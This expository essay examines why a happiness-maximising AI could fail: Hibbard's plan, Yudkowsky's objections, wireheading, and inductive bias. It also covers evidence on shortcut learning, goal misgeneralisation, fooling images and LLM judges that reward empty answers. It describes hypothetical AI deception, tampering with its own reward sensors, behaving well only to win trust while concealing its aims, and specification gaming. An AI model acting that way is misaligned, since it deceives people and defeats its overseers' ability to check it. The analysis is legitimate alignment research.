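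In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers noted that De Brigard never tested Nozick's own scenario. Weijers gave it to students and then changed it in stages. Removing irrelevant worries raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger raised it by another 12, and adding that the stranger had already spent half her life in a machine raised it by 12 more.

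In *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), Hindriks and Douven compared the machine with a pill. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers recruited American adults online and offered them an imaginary machine with varied and sometimes difficult experiences. In one version, their family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
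| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's 1974 machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | A machine for a stranger who has spent half her life in one | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A machine (140 people) | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A machine, after family and friends have entered theirs (101 people) | 68% |

These results make the original refusals poor evidence that contact with reality is good in itself. In Weijers's earlier study, 34 per cent of those who refused had also ignored one of the story's conditions, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, in which 46 per cent of those who chose reality failed to imagine the case as described, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who chose it.

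But not every change to the scenario removes a bias. The pill alters how people feel but leaves them in contact with the world, so it poses a different question. The effect of family and friends is even harder to use in defense of hedonism. In both of Weijers's 2018 versions, the machine supplied enhanced copies of users' loved ones, and participants were told to ignore how their choice would affect others. Anyone who still stayed out of the machine to be with their real family cared about something other than how life would feel.

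Some philosophers have replaced the choice with a comparison between two lives that feel exactly alike, only one of which is real. In a 2017 study by Richard Rowland, more than 90 per cent of participants said that a stranger should choose the real one. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. The question also has what critics call the freebie problem. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that reality has no value of its own should still pick the real life, because it has just as much pleasure and might be better.

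De Brigard still defends the bias explanation. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he added risk aversion as another possible cause of the refusals and pointed to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

Even if he is right about what is good for people, that alone does not justify an AI that imposes it. In the version of the survey most favourable to the machine, 32 per cent of people still said it was better to stay out, and an AI whose only goal was happiness would have no reason to respect their answer. A hedonist can reply that they would be just as happy as everyone else once inside.

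Some people accept that conclusion. In *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky asked whether a universe of brains wired for permanent maximum happiness would be the greatest possible fulfilment of humanity's potential. A reader asked, "Why not just bite the bullet and say yes?" For that reader, a universe of simple bliss is not a counterexample, and describing it more vividly won't make it one. The reader would still need an AI that produced real bliss rather than something that only met the definition of bliss.

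### "More help, more happiness"

In the same essay, Yudkowsky explained why the plan looks sensible. Cooks know that turning up the burner makes water boil sooner, even if they can't say how long it will take. Psychologists call this qualitative reasoning because it deals with the direction of a change, not its size. People can reason about a benevolent AI in the same way. The AI helps people, help makes them happier, and being happier makes them better off, so switching it on seems like a good idea.

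Each step is usually true, but only for the causes of happiness that people know about. For most of human history, people ate what someone had hunted or gathered, but a hospital can now feed a patient through a tube. A capable optimiser similarly finds new ways to reach its goal. Suppose an AI wants to make a lonely man happier. If it can only send messages, it may introduce him to people he likes. If it can also operate on his brain, it could make him perfectly content alone, which may be quicker and more reliable. The AI has the same goal in both cases, but more help means a better life for him only until the operation becomes possible.

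Wireheading means obtaining a reward or pleasure signal directly, without the activity that it normally accompanies. The name comes from experiments with electrodes in the brain, in which rats that could stimulate their own reward centres did so until they passed out. The psychiatrist Robert Heath, who worked with human patients, said that people who felt good did not stimulate themselves constantly. The existing technology may therefore be a poor way to produce permanent bliss, but an AI whose goal was to maximise happiness would have a strong reason to improve it.

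People often object to wireheading because the wirehead stops doing anything useful for others. That objection would be much weaker if machines did all the work, but the worry that the wirehead's new contentment isn't what he wanted would remain.

Yudkowsky concluded that testing a weak AI would not reveal this kind of failure. An AI that can't alter brains has to make people happy in ordinary ways, so its designers will see the behaviour they hoped for. This prediction is more useful than a general warning about bad goals because it includes when and why the behaviour should change. Some such failures may still appear before an AI is more intelligent than people. If a weak system finds a crude shortcut, its designers can learn from it.

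Help can also replace a person's own efforts. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky described help as another agent steering someone's future in roughly the direction they would steer it themselves. A human helper leaves most of that future to the person, but a superintelligence might leave them nothing to do. An AI that cared only about happiness would limit its help if people enjoyed the struggle, but it could also change them so that they no longer missed it.

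An AI could also make people happy by deceiving them. Yudkowsky imagined a parent whose daughter has left on a one-way voyage to colonise a distant supercluster of galaxies. The parent is proud of her and expects never to hear from her again, but then the ship is lost with everyone on board. An AI that valued only happiness would have no reason to tell the parent. A chatbot that learns to please its users has a similar but milder incentive to deceive them.

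The parent's happiness was real before the accident, and nothing in the parent's mind has changed since. Anyone who says it is no longer real is letting an event light years away determine what counts as happiness. They are then using "happiness" to mean "good", and the designers still have to explain what "good" means. This is Yudkowsky's best argument against people who reject every unpleasant example as "not true happiness", because it shows that they have given up the simple goal they started with.

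A machine that steers the world towards happiness could destroy people's knowledge as a side effect, without any aversion to the truth. Similarly, during a chess game, Deep Blue constantly changed the difference between the number of pieces on white squares and the number on black squares, although its program gave that difference no weight.

### Whose happiness, and how to add it up

A committed hedonist can accept the lie and the brain operation but still has to define happiness. The definition might cover pleasure at each moment or a person's judgement of their life as a whole, and the two can conflict. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who had once taken cocaine, refused to call the effect real happiness, but admitted that they would probably have thought it was happiness if someone had secretly given them the drug after they saved a life.

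The designers also have to define whose happiness counts. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI would count a tiny "Super Happy Agent" that is mostly a reward centre storing a large number. If so, making such agents might be the most efficient way to increase total happiness. If not, the designers need a criterion that excludes the agent without also excluding infants or chimpanzees. Teaching a machine to recognise happiness from faces is a separate problem, since even with a perfect detector, the designers would have to decide whose happiness to detect.

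Then the AI has to combine everyone's scores. Suppose a town has 100 people, each with a happiness of 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the AI can bring about one of four futures.

| What the AI does | People and happiness | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the lives of the residents | 100 at 8 | 800 | 8 |
| Does the same and adds 20 slightly less happy people | 100 at 8, 20 at 7 | 940 | 7.8 |
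| Triples the population and lets conditions worsen | 300 at 4 | 1,200 | 4 |
| Improves the residents' lives and adds 900 beings designed for bliss | 100 at 8, 900 at 10 | 9,800 | 9.8 |

If only the first three are possible, an AI that maximises the total triples the population, even though this leaves every original resident less happy. An AI that maximises the average improves the residents' lives and adds nobody. It rejects the 20 newcomers even though they would be very happy and make nobody worse off. Hedonists disagree about which rule is right, so they could agree that only happiness matters and still not know which AI to build.

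### Testing Hibbard's refinements

In June 2006, Hibbard asked his critics to consider averaging, among other refinements, so that the AI would have no motive to change the number of people. Averaging removes the reward for adding people whose lives are barely worth living. But the last row of the table shows that it still rewards an AI for adding people who are happier than the current average, and an AI that can design its own population could easily create such people.

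Hibbard's rule of giving the dead the lowest possible score works for the case he had in mind, the killing of unhappy people. It also answers Yudkowsky's 2008 objection that the simple happiness plan didn't mention death as a bad thing.

But the rule creates new incentives. If death scores −10 and a dying patient's agony scores −9, the AI should keep the patient alive whatever the patient wants. It may also have a reason to prevent births. Someone who lives for 80 years with a happiness score of 8 each year adds 640 points. After death they score −10 a year, so their total falls to zero 64 years later. An AI that planned far enough ahead would have to abolish death or stop people from having children.

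Giving extra weight to unhappiness directs the AI's help to those who need it most. Without that weight, raising ten people's happiness from 5 to 6 is worth 10 points, while raising one person's from −5 to 0 is worth only 5. If unhappiness counts three times as much, helping the unhappy person is worth 15 points and becomes the better choice, which many people would agree with.

If unhappiness counts ten times as much as happiness, a life with 90 happy days for every 10 equally unhappy ones scores 90 − 100 = −10, so the AI would have a reason to prevent such a life. It would also have a strong reason to protect people from every risk of sadness. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, which Yudkowsky mentioned, machines guard people from harm by keeping them in something like playpens, and lobotomise anyone this makes unhappy.

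Hibbard's emphasis on long-term happiness rules out drugs that people later regret. A drug that gives someone one year of happiness at 10 and nine years at −5 scores −35, while a decade at 6 scores 60. But a permanent change to the brain that keeps the person at 10 scores 100, so looking further ahead also strengthens the AI's incentive to find a change that never wears off.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, made this objection at the time, saying that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that people don't recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which they see in someone who is active, has love and meaningful work, and enjoys intelligent conversation. He asked why an AI that recognised happiness as accurately as Powell did would do something that people clearly didn't want.

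Powell replied that he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's AI would pursue only what made them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say and how they live express their emotions, and that the AI would take these expressions into account. This makes his plan much more sensible than one that maximises activity in a pleasure centre. But the AI's goal now includes love, work, curiosity and respect for people's wishes, so it is no longer simple, even if it is called "happiness".

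The wider definition doesn't rule out deception either. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI that understood human psychology and decided that people would be happiest with a god. It invented one, gave people divine tasks that they were proud to complete, and uploaded them to a paradise after death. These people could have everything on Hibbard's list while believing in a god that the AI had made up.

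Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's refinements to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and did not discuss them individually. This was partly excusable, since his criticism concerned how an AI would classify happiness in the first place. But he dismissed them too quickly, because several of the refinements do prevent the failure they were designed for. Their weakness is that a powerful optimiser can switch to the next-best way to raise its score, which each new rule helps determine.

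### When the machine rewards itself

A reinforcement learner might also wirehead itself. In 2008, Yudkowsky objected that an AI whose reward came from seeing happy people could take control of its own cameras and feed itself pictures of them. It would then seek resources to keep the pictures coming for as long as possible, and would no longer need to make people happy.

He described a different design in the same essay. This AI uses its sensors to build a model of the world, then chooses the plan that the model predicts will produce the most happiness. A plan to put false pictures in front of its own cameras scores badly because the model predicts that it will make people no happier.

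Hibbard adopted a design of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations, then calculates utility from the model. Other researchers had already shown formally that agents might choose to deceive their own sensors, and Hibbard argued that this two-step calculation would avoid the problem. He also argued that, under some common assumptions, the agent would choose not to rewrite its utility function, because it would judge the change by its current one.

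This design improved on a reward tied directly to what a machine sees. But its designers have to describe happiness in terms the agent can match to something in a model it has not yet learned. The design also protects only against false observations. An AI that gives someone permanent bliss through an electrode may have an entirely accurate model, and its designers' definition of happiness determines whether it counts that person as a success.

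## The smiling-faces argument and magical categories

Hibbard's 2001 plan relied on machines learning to recognise happiness from examples, so nobody would have to define it. In *Magical Categories*, posted on 24 August 2008, Yudkowsky argued that examples can't convey all that people mean by happiness. He called a short, familiar word, such as "happy" or "good", a "magical category" when people expect it to specify all the behaviour they want from an AI.

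The essay conflates three ways in which the plan could fail. The machine might draw the boundary of "smile" wrongly and count a microscopic drawing of a smiling face. The correct boundary might depend on values that had no influence on the examples. Or the machine might recognise smiles perfectly but produce them by operating on people's faces. Better examples can correct a misplaced boundary, but they would not prevent the third failure, because the machine already recognises smiles correctly.

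### How many rules fit the examples

In machine learning, a concept is a rule that classifies every possible case as "yes" or "no". In his early 2008 essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky had explained why more than one concept almost always fits a given set of examples.

The problem appears even with black-and-white pictures of just 4 pixels. There are 2^4 = 16 such pictures, and a concept either includes or excludes each one, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. Suppose a trainer labels ten of the pictures. A concept that fits those labels can include or exclude each of the other six, so 2^6 = 64 concepts remain. For any unlabelled picture, these 64 form pairs that differ only on that picture. Exactly 32 therefore include it, and the ten labels provide no evidence about it. Even after fifteen labels, two concepts remain, and they differ on the last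 picture.

Yudkowsky's own example was a picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high, or 65,536 pixels in total. There are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) concepts. A learner that treated all these concepts alike would have to see every picture before it could label them reliably. Real learners need far fewer because, like the program that sorted parcels, they favour some rules over others, which researchers call inductive bias.

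The earlier essay illustrates it with an example adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A program has to learn which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind have two values each, which makes 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts. If the program can express only rules that fix some of these features and ignore the others, such as "warm and humid", it has 109 concepts to choose from, including the rule that no day is good.

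The program now receives two examples of good days, both sunny, warm and humid, and one of a bad day that was rainy, cold and humid. Of the 109 concepts, 6 fit all three examples, while more than two million of the full set still do. The restricted program learns quickly because its designers ruled out nearly every concept before it received any examples. But it can never learn the rule "sunny or warm", even if that rule is correct.

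### The smile that nobody labelled

Yudkowsky applied this to Hibbard's plan with two imaginary sets of data. The first, the training set, has three smiles marked "yes" and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car marked "no". The second has eleven new things that the AI meets after it becomes superintelligent, including two nanofactories (hypothetical machines that build objects from individual molecules) and two tiny smiley-faces made of molecules.

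If every concept is allowed, all 2^11 = 2,048 ways to label the new set fit the training set, and Yudkowsky compared two of them.

| New item | Rule the trainers wanted | Another rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| One human smile | Yes | Yes |
| Two molecular smiley-faces | No | Yes |
| Two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | No | No |

The labels aren't enough to determine which of these rules was intended. They record the trainers' judgements about eleven things, but not how the trainers reached them. Yudkowsky described the labels as a shadow that the intended concept casts on the training data, and many different concepts can produce the same labels.

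A program that only sorted photographs could have this flaw for years without doing harm, because nobody would show it a molecular smiley-face. An AI whose reward depends on smiles can decide what to make. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms, so if a smiley-face took 1,000 atoms, one body would provide enough matter for 7 × 10^24 of them. A strong optimiser therefore has a reason to make the objects its concept misclassifies.

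The trainers could add molecular smiley-faces to the training set and mark them "no", but each such addition removes only the wrong rules that someone has thought of. In an earlier version of the example, in a June 2006 email about Hibbard's plan, Yudkowsky used dogs, cats, boats and a car as the negative examples. The rule "any human face" would have fitted those labels as well as "smile" did. The frowns in the 2008 version exclude that rule, but they don't exclude the smiley-faces.

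### The tank detector

Yudkowsky also illustrated the misplaced boundary with a story he had heard in several versions and could not trace. The US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each group, and tested it on the other half. It got every test photograph right, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

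The researchers in the story followed textbook advice by holding back photographs for a test. The test still misled them because, among all 200 photographs, the sky was cloudy in every one with a tank and in none of the others. A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes a case where they give different results.

The writer Gwern Branwen searched for the original source and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the incident probably never happened. The versions he collected differ on the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and whether the tanks were photographed on sunny or cloudy days. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film, one of which had come out darker than the other. None of the versions leads to a first-hand report. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman traced the story to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend".

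Branwen thinks the tank story grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a talk in Los Angeles. Fredkin told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had attended the talk about half a century earlier and heard someone describe a network that could detect tanks. He said he stood up and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

Two researchers at Philco-Ford, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, were working on tank recognition in the early 1960s, and Branwen suspects that the talk was about their project. Kanal later recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report describes image processing that removes differences in overall brightness, so the system may have been unable to make the mistake in the story. According to Branwen, as people repeated Fredkin's question, they came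 to report it as a finding, and secrecy kept the researchers from correcting them. The link between the talk and Philco-Ford is a guess, but the usual story has no first-hand source, which is good reason to doubt it.

Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, and his logical point holds without it, since two rules can give the same answers on every example and different answers later, as the 4-pixel pictures show. But the story also suggests that neural networks commonly fail this way, and an invented incident is no evidence of that. There are real cases. In one, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time, and found that the resulting classifier was relying on the pattern of bubbles, which differed from day to day.

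Branwen doubts that a modern image network would learn to detect overall brightness. Developers often brighten and darken the training pictures at random, and the design of these networks favours edges and shapes. Whether a network learns to rely on a misleading cue therefore depends on its inductive bias and on how its developers prepare the data.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard thought the smiley-face example was absurd. He replied that when people could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by molecular pictures. In his public reply, he added that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face, and that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to learn that distinction.

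Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wishes. A computer can tell two photographs apart by finding any difference between their pixels, so the photographs contain everything it needs. But a picture made of 65,536 black or white pixels has no extra pixel that marks it as a positive example, because whether it is one depends on the concept in question.

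In his 2006 email replying to Hibbard, Yudkowsky reversed the tank story. Suppose the Army had wanted to detect the weather and used the same photographs with the same labels, but a slightly different algorithm had learned to detect tanks. The researchers would have complained that their network was too stupid to notice the clouds. He also wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed just as the original did. That claim is too strong, because a larger network may learn a different rule, but size alone does not ensure that it will learn the intended one.

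Hibbard had asked his critics to assume an AI that recognised emotions as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky preferred to say that it should "classify in the same way humans do", because "accurately" makes the right answer sound like a property of the data. Someone sorting paintings might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint, but Hibbard would not want his AI to make copies of her. People classify the same painting differently depending on their purpose.

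Yudkowsky attributed Hibbard's confidence to anthropomorphic optimism. He argued that Hibbard thought no intelligent machine could count a smiley-face as a smile because doing so would be useless for what Hibbard wanted.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Hibbard, who had said that engineers could train a network to tell smiley-faces from human faces. Training means supplying labels, so he was talking about classification too. Any competent team could include smiley-faces among its negative examples, and Yudkowsky's essay makes it more likely that they would. Yudkowsky's argument then depends on some other object that nobody has thought of labelling. That worry is reasonable, but much harder to test than a prediction about smiley-faces.

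One reader called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples Yudkowsky could have chosen, and suggested instead an AI that puts a drug in the water supply to make everyone content. The drug example is more plausible, but it illustrates a different problem. The AI correctly identifies who is content, but it makes people content by a method its designers would reject.

### Does inductive bias rescue the plan?

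The number of possible concepts can't show that an AI will draw the wrong boundary. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting possible goals applies here too, since no useful learner treats all concepts alike.

Yudkowsky himself wrote that the AI's choice between the two ways to label the smiley-faces depends on how it performs induction, and *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* describes learning as "nearly all inductive bias". The number of possible concepts establishes that the examples leave most of the choice among them to the learner. To conclude that the plan will fail, Yudkowsky also needs to show that the learner's bias will differ from the trainers' judgement in cases that matter, and the number of concepts provides no evidence about that.

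For many categories, two learners with somewhat different preferences for simple rules will probably draw much the same boundary, however many strange alternatives exist. Cats, for example, resemble one another in hundreds of ways and differ from boats in hundreds more.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a more ambitious version of this point in a comment on the essay. He argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine must be very good at forming them. Legg agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, and that a machine with that goal might turn the world into happy faces. But he denied that it would do so by accidentally confusing smiling faces with happy people.

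Legg is probably right about what such a machine would understand, but Hibbard's 2001 plan doesn't use that understanding, because engineers hard-wire the reward first. The machine could later form a much better concept of happiness and still be rewarded according to the old one. Hibbard's 2004 revision lets the recogniser keep learning, so the concept can at least improve, which is a more important change than Yudkowsky acknowledged.

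Yudkowsky compared the approach to the belief, which he dated to the 1950s, that a neural network could learn chess by looking at winning and losing sequences of moves. The comparison has held up poorly, since programs that use neural networks now play chess far better than people do. But those programs have an advantage over a happiness detector, because the rules of chess determine who has won even in positions nobody has seen before.

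Yudkowsky thought the underlying problem could be solved, but not with patches, and he left the solution for later. He expected "happy" in particular to cause trouble because of the kind of category he thought it was.

### Values that left no trace

Yudkowsky posted *Unnatural Categories* about nineteen hours before *Magical Categories*. An unnatural category is one whose boundary depends closely on what people value. His main example began with poison. Nobody can tell by looking at hemlock and carrots what makes one of them a poison, but we can test them by giving them to someone and seeing whether the person dies.

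He then imagined one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing in a hospital. Most people would call only the second one fatal. Both poisons destroy an organ, and someone who wanted only to predict their effects would not need to make that distinction. People make it because they care much more about brains than kidneys.

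People themselves find the line hard to draw when the damage is less complete. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over whether to withdraw her life support. Suppose trainers show an AI pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Even if they label every picture correctly and the AI learns exactly what separates the two groups, according to Yudkowsky, it would have no basis for deciding whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the trainers' beliefs about such patients would not have affected any of the labels.

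More pictures from ancient Greece would not help, because the missing information is in the trainers' minds, and some of it may not be there yet. Yudkowsky believed that moral argument can change people's values as well as clarify them, so on his view the boundary may not be settled until people have had the argument. Until it is settled, an AI can't learn it from the trainers' labels.

Yudkowsky's claim is convincing for labelled pictures but much less so for richer evidence. An AI that had also read Greek plays, laws and funeral speeches would know a good deal about why people mourned the dead and what they valued in the living. It could apply this knowledge to a patient on life support, as an ancient Greek could if someone explained the situation. He concluded that a solution would have to go beyond human-labelled examples and human-written definitions, but in the essay he doesn't consider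 what an AI might learn from people's reasons.

*Unnatural Categories* mentions a cautious policy for hard cases, which is to treat anything that might be a person as a person. This would keep a patient like Schiavo alive while others argued about her status. But the policy works only if the AI notices that a case is uncertain, and a learner may give a confident answer about something quite unlike the examples it learned from.

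*Unnatural Categories* argues that the problem extends beyond noble goals, and that even someone who wanted a universe full of paperclips would struggle to build an AI that made the right ones. Most people can settle whether something is a paperclip by trying it on some paper. But someone who valued paperclips for their own sake might decide, after much thought, that molecular paperclips were not real ones. If that person had shown the AI staples and glue sticks as near misses but had never thought about size, the AI could not find out by experiment whether they would have counted molecular paperclips.

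A reader of the essay explained that people who give an AI a goal have to convey the whole concept, including cases that don't exist yet, because the AI may create them. When people only use a word to describe their surroundings, they can leave its boundaries vague, because nothing around them is a borderline case, and they can invent new words if that changes.

One possible remedy is to have the AI ask its maker for approval. *Unnatural Categories* ends by hinting that "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" have uncertain boundaries too. An AI that needs its maker's approval might get it from a maker who is frightened or has been altered, or from a machine that fits the AI's concept of its maker.

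Yudkowsky had the same objection to Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which agreement from people reinforces the AI's concept of happiness. In the 2006 email he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", and in 2008 he imagined the AI copying things that resembled its programmers and that approved of hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. Asking people for approval is still useful while the AI's only practical way to get a yes is to do something its maker likes, but it fails if the AI can easily produce the yes itself.

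### A perfect smile detector

At the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had succeeded in giving the AI a concept that covered exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it could build things from molecules, it would "rip off your face", wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies.

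This AI has classified everything correctly. The copies are smiles by Hibbard's own standard, but people wanted smiles only as a sign of happiness. The failure is ordinary specification gaming, with the smile as the proxy, and it would happen even if every argument about misplaced category boundaries were wrong.

A reader explained the AI's early good behaviour differently. Its programmers can supply very few smiles compared with the number it could make later. An AI that understood this would behave well mainly to win their trust, and it might claim to have grasped the moral purpose behind its training. This explanation requires an AI that plans far ahead and conceals its aims, whereas Yudkowsky's requires only an AI that doesn't yet have a better way to get smiles.

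Branwen also considers a wrong goal more dangerous than a flawed set of examples. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he argues that the damage from bad data tends to be limited, because the mistakes a system makes in regular use can become new training examples. If the reward is wrong, no amount of data will correct it, and a better algorithm will pursue the wrong thing more effectively. This argument fits the perfect smile detector well, but it is less reassuring about molecular smiley-faces, because people can't correct a mistake if the first one they notice is already a catastrophe.

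Hibbard wanted the AI to recognise happiness from voices and body language as well as faces, so the example of faces wired into smiles is not quite fair to his plan. A wired smile would probably fail the voice and body language tests, but an AI could still satisfy all three by changing the whole person.

Hibbard came to accept a version of this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that his AI would modify people to make it easier to give them "long-term life satisfaction", the goal he had by then substituted for happiness. He cited work by Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey on the general problem, and said he had replaced the idea with a newer design of his own. He still rejected the claim about smiley-faces, and called it moot now that he had admitted what he considered the true error.

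## Do learned categories fail as the essay predicted?

*Magical Categories* predicts trouble only if a learner's inductive bias differs from its trainers' judgement in cases that matter. Yudkowsky had little evidence of such differences in 2008, but researchers have since trained many neural networks and examined what they learned. The results support him much more strongly in some settings than in others.

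### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks relied on. Many of the teams had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one source and the rest from elsewhere, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

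DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 X-rays of COVID patients from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 other X-rays from one American hospital. They also assembled a better-matched dataset from a single region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and measured how often a network ranked a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The networks scored above 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from the other.

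The X-rays carry small letters marking the left or right side of the body, and the style of the letters varied between sources. The researchers swapped these letters between the X-rays of one infected and one uninfected patient. The network's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID rose about a millionfold, while its odds for the infected patient fell by a factor of nearly 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

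The networks probably also used some real signs of lung disease, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Even the scores on the other dataset partly reflected irrelevant features, such as patients' positioning, that happened to predict COVID in both datasets. A network can therefore pass a test at a new hospital while still relying on irrelevant features.

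Researchers call this shortcut learning: relying on a feature that predicts the labels in a dataset but isn't what the labels describe. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists other examples, including pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a network that looks for drains will find patients who are already being treated and may miss those who still need help.

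These cases provide the evidence the tank story could not, but they also show how much depends on the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one particular shortcut in a dataset. The networks found that differences in sharpness and contrast could predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists put together, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, although these networks can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought to look for.

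### Going right instead of reaching the coin

A misplaced boundary is more dangerous in an agent than in a network that only reads X-rays, because it can affect what the agent tries to bring about. The X-ray network can't produce more of the images it gets wrong. The best-known demonstration in an agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent playing a game learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the end of the level.

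In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend. In another of the team's games, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it was always worth picking up every one. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

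Neither agent was gaming its specification, because in specification gaming the unwanted behaviour earns a high score. The designers wanted the first agent to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so, so it lost the reward when it ran past. *Magical Categories* describes trainers who label everything correctly and still fail to convey what they meant, so its argument about misplaced boundaries predicts goal misgeneralisation better than it predicts specification gaming.

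The experiment is limited evidence about more capable systems. Training gave the agent no incentive to track the coin while the coin's position never changed, and the researchers could correct this easily because they knew which two features to separate. Someone training an agent to care about human welfare might not know which features had always occurred together in the training data.

### Images that score too well

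Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran the closest experiment to Yudkowsky's molecular smiley-faces in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They took networks that recognised ordinary pictures well and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that would get the highest possible scores. The algorithm makes random changes to a population of images, scores the results with the network, and keeps a new image if it beats the previous best for any category.

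One network had been trained to recognise handwritten digits. Within 50 generations, the algorithm produced images that the network classified as particular digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence, although they looked like static to people. AlexNet, which had been trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels separately, median confidence was only about 22 per cent after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 categories reached 99 per cent. An algorithm that favoured regular patterns raised the median to 88 per cent in a quarter as many generations, but people still couldn't have said what most of its images were meant to show.

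Once people knew the category, they could often see why an image scored well. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explained that an image needed only the features that distinguish its category from the others. A network can learn to separate baseballs from starfish and lizards by the stitching, and nothing in its training requires it to detect whether the stitching is on a ball.

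Fooling images like these are unrecognisable to people. Adversarial images, by contrast, are ordinary pictures, such as a photograph of a lion, altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network classify them as something else, such as a library. In both cases, a search finds inputs on which the network and people disagree, even though they agree about almost every ordinary photograph.

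Nguyen and colleagues also labelled the fooling images as a new category, retrained each network and ran the search again. The digit network remained easy to fool after many rounds. Retraining worked much better for the photograph network, lowering its median confidence in new fooling images to about 12 per cent. The original photograph network had also been harder to fool about cats and dogs, which made up an unusually large part of its training data. This may be because it was trained on more of them, or because an image that resembles one breed tends to resemble others too. Either explanation gives some hope that richer training makes networks harder to fool.

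### Language models as judges

AlexNet's only information about baseball came from photographs of baseballs. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and developers now use them to grade other models' answers, in tests and to provide reward during training. If broad knowledge were enough to fix a category's boundary, these graders should be hard to fool about something as simple as whether a response contains the right answer.

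Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found otherwise after a training run went wrong. A model being trained to solve problems had begun to give very short responses with no solution, and its judge kept rewarding them. The judge was given the question and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched.

The researchers then gave ten empty responses to a range of judges, using questions from five sets of mathematical and general problems. They also compared some of the judges' verdicts with people's on 500 ordinary answers. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

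| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers | Empty responses marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |
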